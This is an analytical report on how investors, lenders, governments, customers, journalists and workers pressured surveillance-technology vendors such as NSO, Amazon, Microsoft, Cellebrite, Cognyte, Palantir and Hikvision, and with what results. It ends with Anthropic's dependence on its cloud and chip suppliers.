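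The public learned about misuse from people who examined phones. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, reported that someone had tried to install NSO's Pegasus spyware on the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. The authorities arrested him the following year, and NSO's sales kept growing after the report.

### What Novalpina promised and what pension funds could do

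Hulio and Lavie bought NSO back in 2019 with Novalpina's backing. Stephen Peel, one of Novalpina's founders, promised to do "whatever is necessary" to prevent abuse, and NSO said it would follow the United Nations' principles on business and human rights. But Peel told rights groups that Novalpina had looked into the allegations and found nothing to support them. When they asked for evidence, he said Israeli law barred him from disclosing some of what they wanted, according to CyberScoop's *Rights groups probe investments in NSO Group’s private equity firm*.

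Novalpina could have agreed to stricter export terms without the founders' support. It named most of the directors of NSO's holding companies, and a simple majority could decide how to deal with export regulators. Major changes of strategy, such as closing an important sales channel, also needed the vote of at least one director the founders had nominated, so Novalpina might have needed the support of one of those directors to leave a large market.

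Under Novalpina, the board adopted procedures for vetting customers and investigating misuse. NSO reported in 2021 that it had cut off five customers for misuse since 2016, losing $100 million in revenue, according to Villpress' *NSO Group’s 2025 Transparency Report Draws Criticism*. If true, that is a substantial sacrifice, but NSO did not name the customers, so outsiders could not check the claim.

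Many public employees were part-owners of NSO without having chosen to be. Oregon's public pension fund supplied 18% of the money in Novalpina's fund, Alaska's state investment fund 5.1%, South Yorkshire's pension authority 2.7% and East Riding's pension fund 1.4%. Novalpina's fund initially held 68.6% of the company through which it and the founders owned NSO, so Oregon's indirect stake was about 12%. Oregon had no vote at NSO, although Engine No. 1 won seats on ExxonMobil's board with a far smaller stake.

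Investors in a private equity fund, called limited partners, usually cannot make it sell a particular company. They commit their money for years, and a general partner, here Novalpina, chooses the companies and votes the shares. A limited partner can ask questions, refuse to invest in the next fund or try to sell its stake, probably at a discount.

In May 2019 Citizen Lab's director, Ron Deibert, asked the South Yorkshire authority how NSO fitted the authority's policy of considering human rights. The authority's fund director, George Graham, told CyberScoop that staff had met Novalpina and were "content with the approach being taken", though they wanted more detail on practical steps. Oregon's spokesman said it did not comment on companies in private equity funds, and Alaska's fund did not reply. South Yorkshire published its holdings every quarter, but few of its 160,000 contributors and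 pensioners would have known that its Novalpina investment included NSO.

Publicity affected one of Novalpina's shareholders more quickly. Yana Peel, Stephen Peel's wife, ran the Serpentine Galleries in London. She resigned in June 2019 after press coverage of her link to NSO. That August she transferred her Novalpina shares to her husband, but NSO did not lose an owner or a customer.

Limited partners also have a stronger power, which is to vote to replace the general partner. Novalpina's investors used it in 2021, after the firm's founders fell out, and the consulting firm Berkeley Research Group (BRG) took over the fund. The quarrel seems to explain the vote better than concern about Pegasus does. Replacing the general partner did not give outsiders much control over NSO. BRG told members of the European Parliament that NSO's executives shared little information with it. By 2022 BRG considered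 the fund's shares in NSO worthless.

### The blacklist and the debt

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which meant that exporters needed a licence to send the company American goods or technology. The department said NSO had supplied spyware that foreign governments used against journalists, activists and others. Although other governments could still buy Pegasus, the listing made it much harder for NSO to buy American equipment and software, and it showed banks and potential buyers that dealing with the company was risky.

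Within weeks of the listing, the credit-rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on its loans. The next year, the American defence company L3Harris dropped talks to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected. Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors* describes years of losses after the listing. NSO was reportedly worth $1 billion in 2019, and American investors bought control of it in 2025 for tens of millions of dollars.

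NSO's efforts to escape the listing suggest that it mattered to the company, although Tech Policy Press' *Washington's Pegasus Spyware Problem* calls it largely symbolic. *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that NSO spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying in the United States between 2020 and 2024, and that it tried to get the listing raised at a meeting between President Biden and Israel's prime minister. The listing came in November 2021, the same month that Apple sued NSO and Israel reportedly cut the number of countries eligible to buy its companies' cyber tools from 102 to 37. Some of NSO's losses would probably have come without the listing.

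NSO's debt made every lost sale more dangerous to the company. Lenders had supplied roughly $500 million for its 2019 buyout. At an illustrative interest rate of 10%, interest alone would have been $50 million a year, a fifth of NSO's 2018 revenue. Payments that large would have made it hard for NSO to afford to drop a customer over human rights.

NSO's lenders pushed for sales. The Financial Times reported in 2022 that BRG wanted to stop new business with high-risk customers, and that the lenders' lawyers complained this was keeping NSO from finding new customers. So the listing, which was meant to restrain NSO, also gave its lenders a stronger reason to oppose limits on its sales.

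In March 2023 the lenders transferred NSO to a holding company owned solely by Lavie. He made few public promises, and outsiders still relied mainly on the company's own reports, which listed six customers suspended or dropped in 2022 and 2023 at a cost of $57 million. NSO survived, though reports about its finances differ. People familiar with the company told Calcalist that Lavie had brought it close to break-even or even a small profit. Internal documents from WhatsApp's lawsuit show a loss of about $12 million in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *US investor consortium buys controlling stake in spyware developer NSO Group* (2025).

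### What WhatsApp's lawsuit achieved

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, sued NSO in 2019 after discovering an attack on about 1,400 of its users through its own service. Rights groups and researchers identified more than 100 of the targets as activists, journalists and other members of civil society. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 for its losses and $167 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

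Judge Phyllis Hamilton found the punitive award against NSO excessive and cut it to about $4 million, as Kovacs (2025) reported in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*. She limited it to nine times the compensatory damages. NSO could treat the total of about $4.4 million as a business expense, since many governments pay more than that for Pegasus, which reportedly costs between $3 million and $30 million.

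The judge's order permanently barring NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users looked more serious. NSO had argued that such an order could put it out of business. The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Meta asked the court to hold NSO in contempt over new phishing messages meant to trick people into opening malicious links. Hamilton refused the request in October.

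WhatsApp's evidence came from one Meta security engineer, who said he had found 23 accounts with technical signs of NSO testing. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he found them, because spyware makers could use the explanation to avoid detection. Judge Hamilton ruled that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by withholding detail and had not proved its case, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*. Apple had dropped its own lawsuit in 2024 for a similar reason. An AI developer that accused a rival of stealing its model might also have to choose between proving its case and protecting its security methods.

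WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO was more successful at getting information. It produced NSO's financial figures and evidence about who runs Pegasus. NSO had always said that only its customers operate the system and that its staff cannot see what those customers collect, but WhatsApp used NSO's own documents and testimony to argue that the company played a much larger part. None of NSO's owners had disclosed anything comparable.

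It is still unclear whether NSO can see the information its customers collect. On 2 December 2026, a day after Polish prosecutors announced charges against nine people, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO "had full access" to information the previous government had collected with Pegasus. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) reports that NSO did not respond to the allegation. Amnesty International's Elina Castillo Jiménez told Starks that governments have to trust the company's assurances because nobody audits them independently.

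### NSO's American owners

In October 2025 NSO confirmed that American investors had taken control but did not disclose their names or the exact price. A spokesman said the Israeli authorities would continue to supervise the company fully, according to heise online's *US investors take over spyware manufacturer NSO Group*. David Friedman, ambassador to Israel in Donald Trump's first term, became chairman in November. Executives hoped the sale would help get NSO off the blacklist and back into the American market, as Kabri wrote in *Former US ambassador to Israel named chair of spyware firm NSO Group*.

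The new owners promised stronger governance and accountability. Lavie left, and so did the chief executive, Yaron Shohat. Friedman said he would use his ties to the Trump administration to help rebuild the business and recruit American police agencies as customers. NSO's 2025 transparency report left out the figures on suspended customers that earlier editions had included, according to Villpress.

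Researchers also kept finding Pegasus on critics' phones. In October 2026 Citizen Lab confirmed that a device belonging to Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of Serbia's anti-corruption protests, had been infected that year. It was the second confirmed Pegasus infection in Serbia that year (Otto, 2026, *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom*). The new owners may have inherited the customer's contract, but they had months to review it.

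NSO's owners lost a great deal of money, but the pressure did much less to protect the people targeted with the company's spyware. Of the measures outsiders took, the listing did the most damage and the lawsuit revealed the most information. Investors' questions led to policies and reassurances, but there is no public evidence that they stopped any particular sale.

### Does American investment give regulators more control?

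NSO is part of a trend of growing American investment in spyware. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, mapped 561 companies, people and investors in the spyware market across 46 countries between 1992 and 2024. The number of American investors rose from 11 to 31 in a year. Israel had 26 and Italy 12, according to The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024*. These are counts of investors, not amounts of money, and they include only investors that left a public trace.

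Many vendors make themselves hard to trace. Hacking Team became Memento Labs, and Candiru, another Israeli spyware maker, is now Saito Tech. One of NSO's main companies began as L.E.G.D. Company and became Q Cyber Technologies. Vendors also move between jurisdictions, and registries in places such as Israel and the British Virgin Islands reveal little about a company's history. The study found ten resellers in Mexico alone, some of which apparently wrote misleading contracts to hide that the product was Pegasus. A pension fund that promised to avoid NSO would need to recognise the names of its companies and resellers, and a regulator that blacklisted one company would need to watch for its successor.

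Graham and colleagues think American investment undermines American policy. Their clearest example is the American firm Integrity Partners, which invested in Candiru in 2025 even though Candiru had been on the Entity List since 2021. The list restricts exports to a company but does not generally prohibit Americans from buying shares in it.

Uren (2025), in *Good News*, argues the opposite, that officials can influence American owners more easily because these owners have more to lose from American sanctions and more to gain from American government contracts. Uren's example is Paragon, an Israeli vendor that the American firm AE Industrial Partners bought in 2024. Paragon asked which countries the United States would accept as customers and reportedly got a list of about 35. When researchers found its spyware on the phones of Italian journalists and activists, Paragon ended its contracts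 with Italy.

Paragon's response was better than most of NSO's, but vetting did not prevent the abuse, and the company acted only after outsiders exposed it. Uren's argument also depends on a government that wants to use its leverage, and Uren doubted that the Trump administration cared enough. In December 2025 the administration lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, another spyware vendor.

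American ownership could also weaken the existing restrictions. Panagiotopoulos suggests that moving to an American corporate structure might make NSO's listing irrelevant, because the list covers foreign entities. Someone who buys a blacklisted company cheaply can make a large profit if the government removes it from the list. That gives the buyer a reason to improve the company's conduct, but also a reason to hire the president's friends to lobby for its removal, and at NSO the lobbying is much more visible than the improvement.

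### How Sandvine got off the blacklist

The Canadian company Sandvine shows that a listing can change whom a vendor sells to. Its equipment lets internet providers inspect and manage traffic, but governments can also use it to block websites or redirect people to spyware. Francisco Partners, which still owned NSO at the time, bought Sandvine in 2017. Researchers and journalists linked Sandvine's equipment to abuses in Turkey, Egypt and Belarus, and in 2020 the company ended its Belarus contract after press reports.

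The Commerce Department put Sandvine on the Entity List in February 2024 over censorship and surveillance in Egypt. Sandvine's lenders took control from Francisco Partners that year, and new managers decided to sell only in democracies. By October, the company had left 32 countries and was preparing to leave another 24. The department took it off the list that month. It later changed its name to AppLogic Networks.

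The promise of removal gave Sandvine a clear reason to act, and the department could check specific steps such as leaving Egypt. Sandvine also had an easier choice than NSO because phone companies in democracies buy its equipment for ordinary traffic management, so it could drop repressive governments and stay in business. An AI developer with many kinds of customers would be closer to Sandvine's position, since it could give up one dangerous use without closing.

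### Clearview AI's victims become part-owners

Clearview AI, a private American company, copied billions of photographs from the internet so that police could search for a person by face. After The New York Times exposed it in 2020, large websites demanded that it stop taking their users' pictures, but it kept the database. European regulators have since fined it more than €90 million. Clearview disputes their authority and has no European offices, so the fines are hard to collect.

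An Illinois privacy law had more effect because it lets individuals sue companies that collect their faceprints without consent. In 2022, Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private businesses nationwide to settle a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union. It could still sell to police outside Illinois.

Other claimants sued Clearview for money it did not have. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave them a claim worth 23% of the company, or about $52 million at its estimated value of $225 million. They would be paid if Clearview went public or was sold, or they could take a share of its revenue instead. The settlement gave them no control rights, so they could not vote to make Clearview delete photographs.

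The settlement also rewards the claimants when Clearview grows. If more police forces sign up and the company's value doubles, the claim could be worth about $104 million. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the deal, partly because it did not restrict Clearview's conduct. The judge was concerned that a large cash award might bankrupt the company and leave claimants with almost nothing. Compensating people harmed by AI with shares in the developer would create the same problem of giving them a financial interest in the developer's growth.

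### Flock Safety and its city customers

Flock Safety, a private company in Atlanta, runs cameras that record passing cars' number plates. Police in thousands of American communities use the cameras, and many share the records with police elsewhere. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local officers had searched the network for federal immigration agents, and that a Texas officer had searched nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. Illinois officials then found that Flock had given the federal border agency access to the state's data.

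Unlike the pension funds invested in NSO, city councils could debate their Flock contracts in public and refuse to renew them. Austin let its contract lapse in 2025, and Evanston, Illinois, ended its own after the state's findings. Flock paused its pilot projects with federal agencies and added filters to block some searches that state laws prohibit. These changes came within months, though Illinois law and bad publicity also put pressure on the company.

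Flock loses little money when one city cancels. A city with 20 cameras pays about $60,000 a year, at roughly $3,000 a camera, and investors valued the company at $7.5 billion in 2025. Residents of a city that cancels still drive past cameras in the next town. Some customers press Flock to share less data, but many police departments want it to share more because that helps them find stolen cars and suspects.

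## What pressure has worked on listed surveillance vendors?

Listed surveillance vendors have changed their sales mostly after journalists or researchers exposed a particular customer, or after governments imposed sanctions. People who object to a listed vendor can also buy its shares, vote them and read its filings, which critics of the privately held NSO could not do. Amazon stopped police from using its face-recognition software in 2020, two weeks after its shareholders voted down proposals about it. Palantir kept working for American immigration enforcement, although most of its outside investors reportedly wanted a human rights review.

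### Amazon and face recognition

In 2019 Jeff Bezos controlled 16% of Amazon's shares, so other investors could have outvoted him. Since 2016 the company had been selling Rekognition, software that compares a face in a photograph with a database of faces, to buyers that included police in Oregon and Florida. The American Civil Liberties Union revealed the police sales in 2018 (ACLU, 2020), then ran photographs of members of Congress through the software, which wrongly matched 28 of them with mugshots. Amazon replied that the testers had set the confidence threshold too low, but critics feared that police would make the same mistake and arrest innocent people, especially people with darker skin.

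In 2018, Amazon staff asked Bezos to stop selling Rekognition, the company's facial recognition software, to governments. Investors then filed two proposals for the 2019 annual meeting, one to stop these sales unless an independent evaluation found that Rekognition did not contribute to rights violations, and the other to commission an outside study of the risks. Amazon tried to exclude both, but the SEC made it hold the votes, according to WTVR's *Amazon wins facial recognition vote* (2019). Computer Weekly reported that the board argued it had not received a "single report" of harmful use and that people could misuse laptops and cameras too.

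The first proposal is a rare case of shareholders voting on whether a company should sell an AI product at all. *Amazon facial recognition ban won just 2% of shareholder vote* (Dastin, 2019) reports that it won 2.4% of the vote, while the proposal for a study won 27.5%. Open MIC, which organised the campaign for the study, calculated that 37% of shareholders other than Bezos had supported it (*In Strong Showing for First-of-its-Kind Shareholder Proposal*). Most outside investors therefore opposed even a study, and very few voted to end sales. A request for a study won 40.7% at a later meeting, according to PRI's *Rekognition*.

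Amazon shareholders rejected another set of proposals on surveillance on 27 May 2020. George Floyd had died under a Minneapolis police officer's knee two days earlier, and protests were spreading across the country. On 8 June, IBM told Congress that it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition. Two days later, Amazon announced a one-year halt on police use of its own system, saying that Congress needed time to write rules. Pisani (2020) noted in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* that the company did not explain the timing.

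The protests and IBM's decision best explain the timing. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* quotes an analyst at the digital rights group Access Now who credited years of pressure from investors and civil society. That is plausible too, because the long campaign had made police use of Rekognition an obvious thing for Amazon to give up. Giving it up also cost Amazon little money. The Washington Post had reported in 2019 that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, paid about $7 a month for its searches.

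Amazon did not say whether the halt covered federal agencies, according to Courthouse News. In May 2021 Amazon extended the halt indefinitely, ACLU of Washington (2021) reported. When the Justice Department disclosed in 2024 that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, Amazon said the halt applied only to police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations.

### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

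No single shareholder controls Microsoft's votes, so its managers have more reason than Palantir's to worry about investors. Microsoft came under pressure over Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance unit, which used the company's Azure cloud service to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former staff, had been campaigning against Microsoft's Israeli military contracts since 2024. The Associated Press described those contracts in February 2025. In May, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza, Fortune reported.

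On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200's system captured millions of mobile phone calls a day. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* reported that leaked documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, though it was unclear how much belonged to the unit. On 15 August, Microsoft announced a new review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. Later that month, protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026)). About a dozen employees lost their jobs or were arrested after protests, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access products over Gaza surveillance*.

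Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services on 25 September, 50 days after the article. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without looking at its customer's data. Microsoft's reviewers had examined only the company's own business records, such as accounts and emails.

The new evidence best explains the decision. Microsoft reached a different conclusion in September than in May, although it had the same customer, the same rules against mass surveillance and largely the same investors. The protests also grew that summer and probably made the article harder to ignore. Shareholders had raised concerns too. At the annual meeting that December, a request for a report on the company's data operations in places with poor human rights records won 27.5% of the vote, slightly more than the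 proposal on its human rights checks, according to Microsoft.

JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, campaigned against the proposal on human rights checks because it saw it as part of a movement to boycott Israel. The two organisations welcomed the proposal's defeat and warned that support for such campaigns was growing (ADL (2025)).

The withdrawal may not have protected many people. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, before Microsoft acted, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to The Guardian's request for comment, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. A supplier that leaves a customer can be replaced, just as an investor who sells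 can be.

In June 2026 Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The company promised tighter checks before national security contracts and further reviews when a customer's circumstances change. Staff can now report concerns anonymously through a dedicated channel. Microsoft still supplies Israel's defence ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation.

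The account does not mention the reported firing in May of the head of Microsoft's Israeli business. EFF, a digital rights group, complained that outsiders had to infer whether the investigation had led to the firing. EFF and four other organisations had asked Microsoft that month to publish the full findings. In August, protest organisers were still calling for Microsoft to cut its remaining ties (KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026)).

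### Cellebrite's withdrawals

Cellebrite, an Israeli company, makes tools that unlock phones and copy their contents, usually when police physically have the phone. It listed on Nasdaq in August 2021, and the Japanese company Sun Corporation kept the largest stake.

In the year or so before its listing, Cellebrite left several countries where police had reportedly used its tools against protesters or critics. It stopped selling to China and Hong Kong in 2020, citing changes in American rules. It stopped selling to Russia and Belarus in March 2021 and to Bangladesh later that year. Eitay Mack, an Israeli human rights lawyer, had filed court petitions over some of these sales, and journalists had reported on them. Cellebrite said in its listing documents that it avoided certain countries partly because of human rights concerns. The planned listing may have contributed to these exits, since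 a company seeking American investors had good reason to drop its most embarrassing customers. But the petitions, press reports and American rules came at about the same time, so the listing's effect is hard to separate from theirs.

In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian police and the domestic intelligence agency had used Cellebrite's tools on the phones of journalists and activists. One of them was Slaviša Milanov, an investigative reporter. In February 2024 police stopped his car, took him to a station and confiscated his phone, which was then allegedly infected with spyware (The Record).

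After an investigation, Cellebrite announced on 25 February 2025 that it had stopped "the relevant customers" from using its products, according to Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025). It did not name the customers. *Cellebrite suspends services to Serbia after confirming its technology was misused* (2025), by the Slavko Ćuruvija Foundation, a Serbian press freedom organisation, treats the decision as confirmation of Amnesty's findings. Cellebrite (2025) was more careful, saying that it took allegations of misuse seriously and had looked into each claim, but it did not publish what it found.

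Amnesty's technical evidence is the best explanation for the suspension, which came ten weeks after the report. Serbia is also a small market, so Cellebrite lost little by suspending those customers. Outsiders were still finding abuses one country at a time. In January 2026 Citizen Lab, the research centre that had exposed NSO's spyware, reported that Jordanian authorities had used Cellebrite's tools on activists' phones.

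### Cognyte and Norway's sovereign fund

Cognyte is an Israeli surveillance company that the American software company Verint spun off and listed on Nasdaq in 2021. Its customers include national security services. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, held 0.87% of the shares. At the time, an independent Council on Ethics advised the fund's manager, Norway's central bank, on which companies to exclude.

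The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude Cognyte Software Ltd from investment* (2022) draws on years of reports by journalists, rights groups and the United Nations. Amnesty International had seen documents showing that a phone company in South Sudan paid Verint at least $762,236 between 2015 and 2017 at the request of the authorities, whose security service had been accused of torture and murder. Someone in Azerbaijan who had received Verint's training said people there had asked how to find out a person's sexual orientation from Facebook. Meta reported in December 2021 that it had deleted about 100 accounts Cognyte had created to trick people into giving up information.

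The council corresponded with Cognyte for almost a year. The company referred to its codes of conduct, would not discuss specific allegations and said that Meta had taken no action against it. In its annual report to the SEC, however, Cognyte acknowledged Meta's finding that it had broken the platform's rules. Securities rules for listed companies had apparently produced more information than direct questions from one of Cognyte's owners. But in the report, Cognyte discussed human rights mainly as a risk to its reputation.

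In June 2022 the council recommended excluding Cognyte, complaining of "only superficial answers". The central bank considered milder measures but decided in December to exclude the company, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Norway’s Pension Fund Global Excludes 3 Firms Over Human Rights Violations*. There is no public evidence that Cognyte then dropped a customer. The fund's stake was worth 79 million kroner (about $9 million) at the end of 2021, small enough for other investors to absorb easily.

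Excluding Cognyte also cost the fund almost nothing, because the stake was less than one hundred-thousandth of the fund's assets. Excluding large technology companies would cost it far more. In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, whose bulldozers Israel had used in Gaza and the West Bank. The US State Department said it was "very troubled" (Reuters' *Norway pauses wealth fund’s ethical divestments*). That November, Norway's parliament suspended the exclusion rules. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared that the same reasoning would force the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their work for Israel (The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules* (2025)).

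Stoltenberg put the possible sales at up to $230 billion, about 11% of the fund, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025). Cecilie Hellestveit, one of the council members who had signed the Cognyte recommendation, resigned in protest. She said the technology holdings had never been at risk (Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025)). Whichever of them was right about the council's plans, Norway's government had changed the rules rather than risk an expensive sale.

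Under the interim rules, the council passes information to the central bank but no longer recommends exclusions (Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025*). In October 2026 an expert committee proposed making much of this permanent. The bank would normally try to influence a company first and, if that failed, decide for itself whether to exclude it (NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026)). Most of the public anger was about another proposal, to allow investment in some makers of nuclear weapons. The government will decide after a consultation (Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026)). A fund that talks to companies first may learn more from them, but they have less reason to listen if they know it cannot afford to sell its shares.

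### Palantir and immigration enforcement

Palantir's founders normally control just under half of its votes. The company makes software that helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that detains and deports migrants, combine records from many sources. In 2019 more than 200 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Alexander Karp, about the ICE work, and activists protested outside the company's offices. Palantir, which was still private, renewed the contract.

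Palantir kept working for ICE after it listed in 2020. It had often defended itself by saying that it worked for the agency's criminal investigators rather than its deportation branch. That became harder to argue in April 2025, when ICE gave it a $30 million contract for a system to help select people for deportation and track their departure. In August the US Army combined its Palantir contracts into an agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

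Investors have tried selling their shares. Storebrand, a Norwegian asset manager, sold about $24 million of Palantir shares in 2024 because it feared the company's work for Israel might breach international humanitarian law. By the end of 2025 the shares were worth about four times as much.

Other investors tried voting for a human rights impact assessment at Palantir in 2026. Investor Advocates for Social Justice reports that 56% of non-insider investors supported the proposal, according to a Catholic congregation that co-sponsored it. That is much higher than the support for similar proposals at Microsoft and Amazon. But the founders could defeat the proposal without any help. If outsiders hold half the votes and all of them vote, 56% of them is only 28% of the total.

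Founder control explains why such a vote has little effect, but not why Palantir wants the work. Governments provided more than half of its revenue in 2024, and Karp publicly defends its military and immigration contracts. With ordinary shares, Palantir might have published the assessment, but its investors would still have had a strong financial reason to keep the government happy.

### Hikvision and Xinjiang

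Hikvision, one of the world's largest makers of security cameras, is listed in Shenzhen, but a Chinese state-owned electronics group controls it with about two-fifths of the shares. In 2016 and 2017 Hikvision won five contracts to build surveillance systems, including cameras at mosques, in Xinjiang, where the authorities detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Journalists and industry researchers began to publicise the contracts soon afterwards.

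The strongest outside pressure came from the US government. It barred its agencies from buying Hikvision's equipment in 2018, put the company on the Entity List in 2019 and later barred Americans from owning its shares. In March 2023 it added the five Hikvision subsidiaries that ran the Xinjiang projects to the Entity List. In a 2020 recommendation on Hikvision, the Norwegian Council on Ethics concluded that surveillance equipment sales had enabled serious human rights violations.

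Hikvision hired an American lawyer to review the contracts and denied knowingly taking part in abuses. In late 2024 it disclosed that it was ending the five projects and closing those subsidiaries. The American restrictions are the most likely reason, although Hikvision took five years to act after the first listing, and the projects may have been losing value anyway. Its revenue meanwhile grew from about 50 billion yuan in 2018 to more than 90 billion. Ordinary shareholders could not have forced an earlier exit, because the Chinese state was both the main owner and the customer.

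### Who acted first, and what the cases can prove

The table gives the first significant source of public pressure in each case. Quieter objections may have come earlier.

| Company | Main owner or voting bloc | Who pressed first | Who followed | What the company did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Nobody has a majority | A civil liberties group, in 2018 | Staff, investors, then mass protests | Halted police use of face recognition in 2020 |
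| Microsoft | Nobody has a majority | Staff, in 2024 | Journalists, then investors | Disabled some services to one military unit in 2025 |
| Cellebrite, in Serbia | Sun Corporation, the largest holder at listing | A human rights group, in 2024 | Serbian press groups | Suspended the customers in 2025 |
| Cognyte | Public shareholders | Journalists, while it was part of Verint | Rights groups, Meta, then Norway's fund | No known change in customers |
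| Palantir | Its founders | Journalists and activists | Staff, then investors | Kept and expanded the contracts |
| Hikvision | The Chinese state | Journalists and researchers | The US government | Ended five Xinjiang contracts in 2024 |

Journalists and rights groups tend to act first, because others cannot object to a sale until they hear of it. Neither investors nor paying customers acted first in any of these cases. But journalists and rights groups are not necessarily the strongest influence. Reporters exposed the work of Palantir and Hikvision years ago, yet Palantir expanded its work, and Hikvision did not yield until the United States had imposed several rounds of sanctions.

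These six cases cannot show how often pressure works, because the companies are well known only through public disputes. The table leaves out vendors that nobody exposed and companies that quietly turned down a police contract after a fund manager called. Private persuasion may therefore work better, and abuse may go unpunished more often, than the table suggests.

These cases are much more useful for disproving simple claims than for separating the effects of different pressures. Amazon shows that a company can give way soon after its shareholders have voted against doing so, and Palantir shows that support from most outside investors may not be enough to force a change. But because IBM's decision coincided with the protests of June 2020, it is unclear whether that decision alone would have moved Amazon.

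Most of the concessions also cost the companies little. Amazon gave up small police accounts, Microsoft disabled some services for one unit, and Cellebrite stopped serving a few customers in a small country. Similar publicity might achieve less if the goal were to delay an AI developer's main model.

Listed vendors do not seem to have responded more often than private ones. Four of these six listed vendors made a visible change, but so did the private companies Sandvine, Paragon, Clearview and Flock, and Sandvine's withdrawal from dozens of countries went further than anything Amazon or Microsoft did. The listed companies did disclose more. Investors can read Amazon's vote totals, Cognyte's admission about Meta and Hikvision's notice that it was leaving Xinjiang. But Unit 8200's recordings came to light through leaks, and the abuses in Serbia through examinations of victims' phones.

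## When do governments, lenders, customers and workers matter more than owners?

People without voting shares matter most when an AI company needs something that only they can provide. Governments and journalists often got surveillance vendors to change their behavior when shareholders could not, and AI developers depend even more on outsiders for chips, loans and scarce researchers. Outsiders sometimes push for less caution. In 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on the use of its models, and the company's trust could not protect it from the consequences.

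### Suppliers that own shares but have no votes

Amazon and Google own about 28% of Anthropic, and they also rent it chips, resell its models and sell competing AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). They have no ordinary votes, so they rely on contracts for influence. Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft for computing, whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The payments fall due only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

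Anthropic also depends on cloud companies for sales. Their online marketplaces supplied 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). In a dispute, a cloud company could threaten both Anthropic's computing and its sales. The threat is less credible from Amazon and Google, which would lose money by carrying it out because they own part of Anthropic and rent computing to it.

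Of the funding Google committed to Anthropic in April 2026, $30 billion depends on milestones, according to Fortune (2026). Rijo reports that Google can tie this sum to revenue targets, which are blacked out in the published contract. If, for example, $10 billion depended on reaching a certain revenue by the end of June, and a new model needed three more months of safety testing, finishing the tests before release could cost Anthropic both the model's early sales and the $10 billion.

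Anthropic has enough cash, especially since its listing, to survive losing one instalment of a supplier's funding, though a developer with little cash might not. Selling shares to the public therefore makes a developer less dependent on suppliers for money, but it does much less to reduce its dependence on them for chips, since few companies can provide chips in the quantities Anthropic needs.

The contracts also limit how much of Anthropic its suppliers may own. Google's limit is 15%, and Rijo reports a 12% limit for Amazon. Yet EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) puts Amazon's expected stake above that limit. Shares may be counted differently for the limit, but press accounts do not explain the discrepancy.

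The chipmaker Broadcom is also a lender. It leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary, which can pay the quarterly fees with up to $42 billion of notes (promises to pay later). Notes normally carry 9% annual interest, but those issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13%. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter, so a $1 billion note would grow by about $93 million in its first year at the lower rate and $136 million at the higher one. The higher rate makes breaking the agreement expensive, but it does not give Broadcom a say over which models Anthropic releases.

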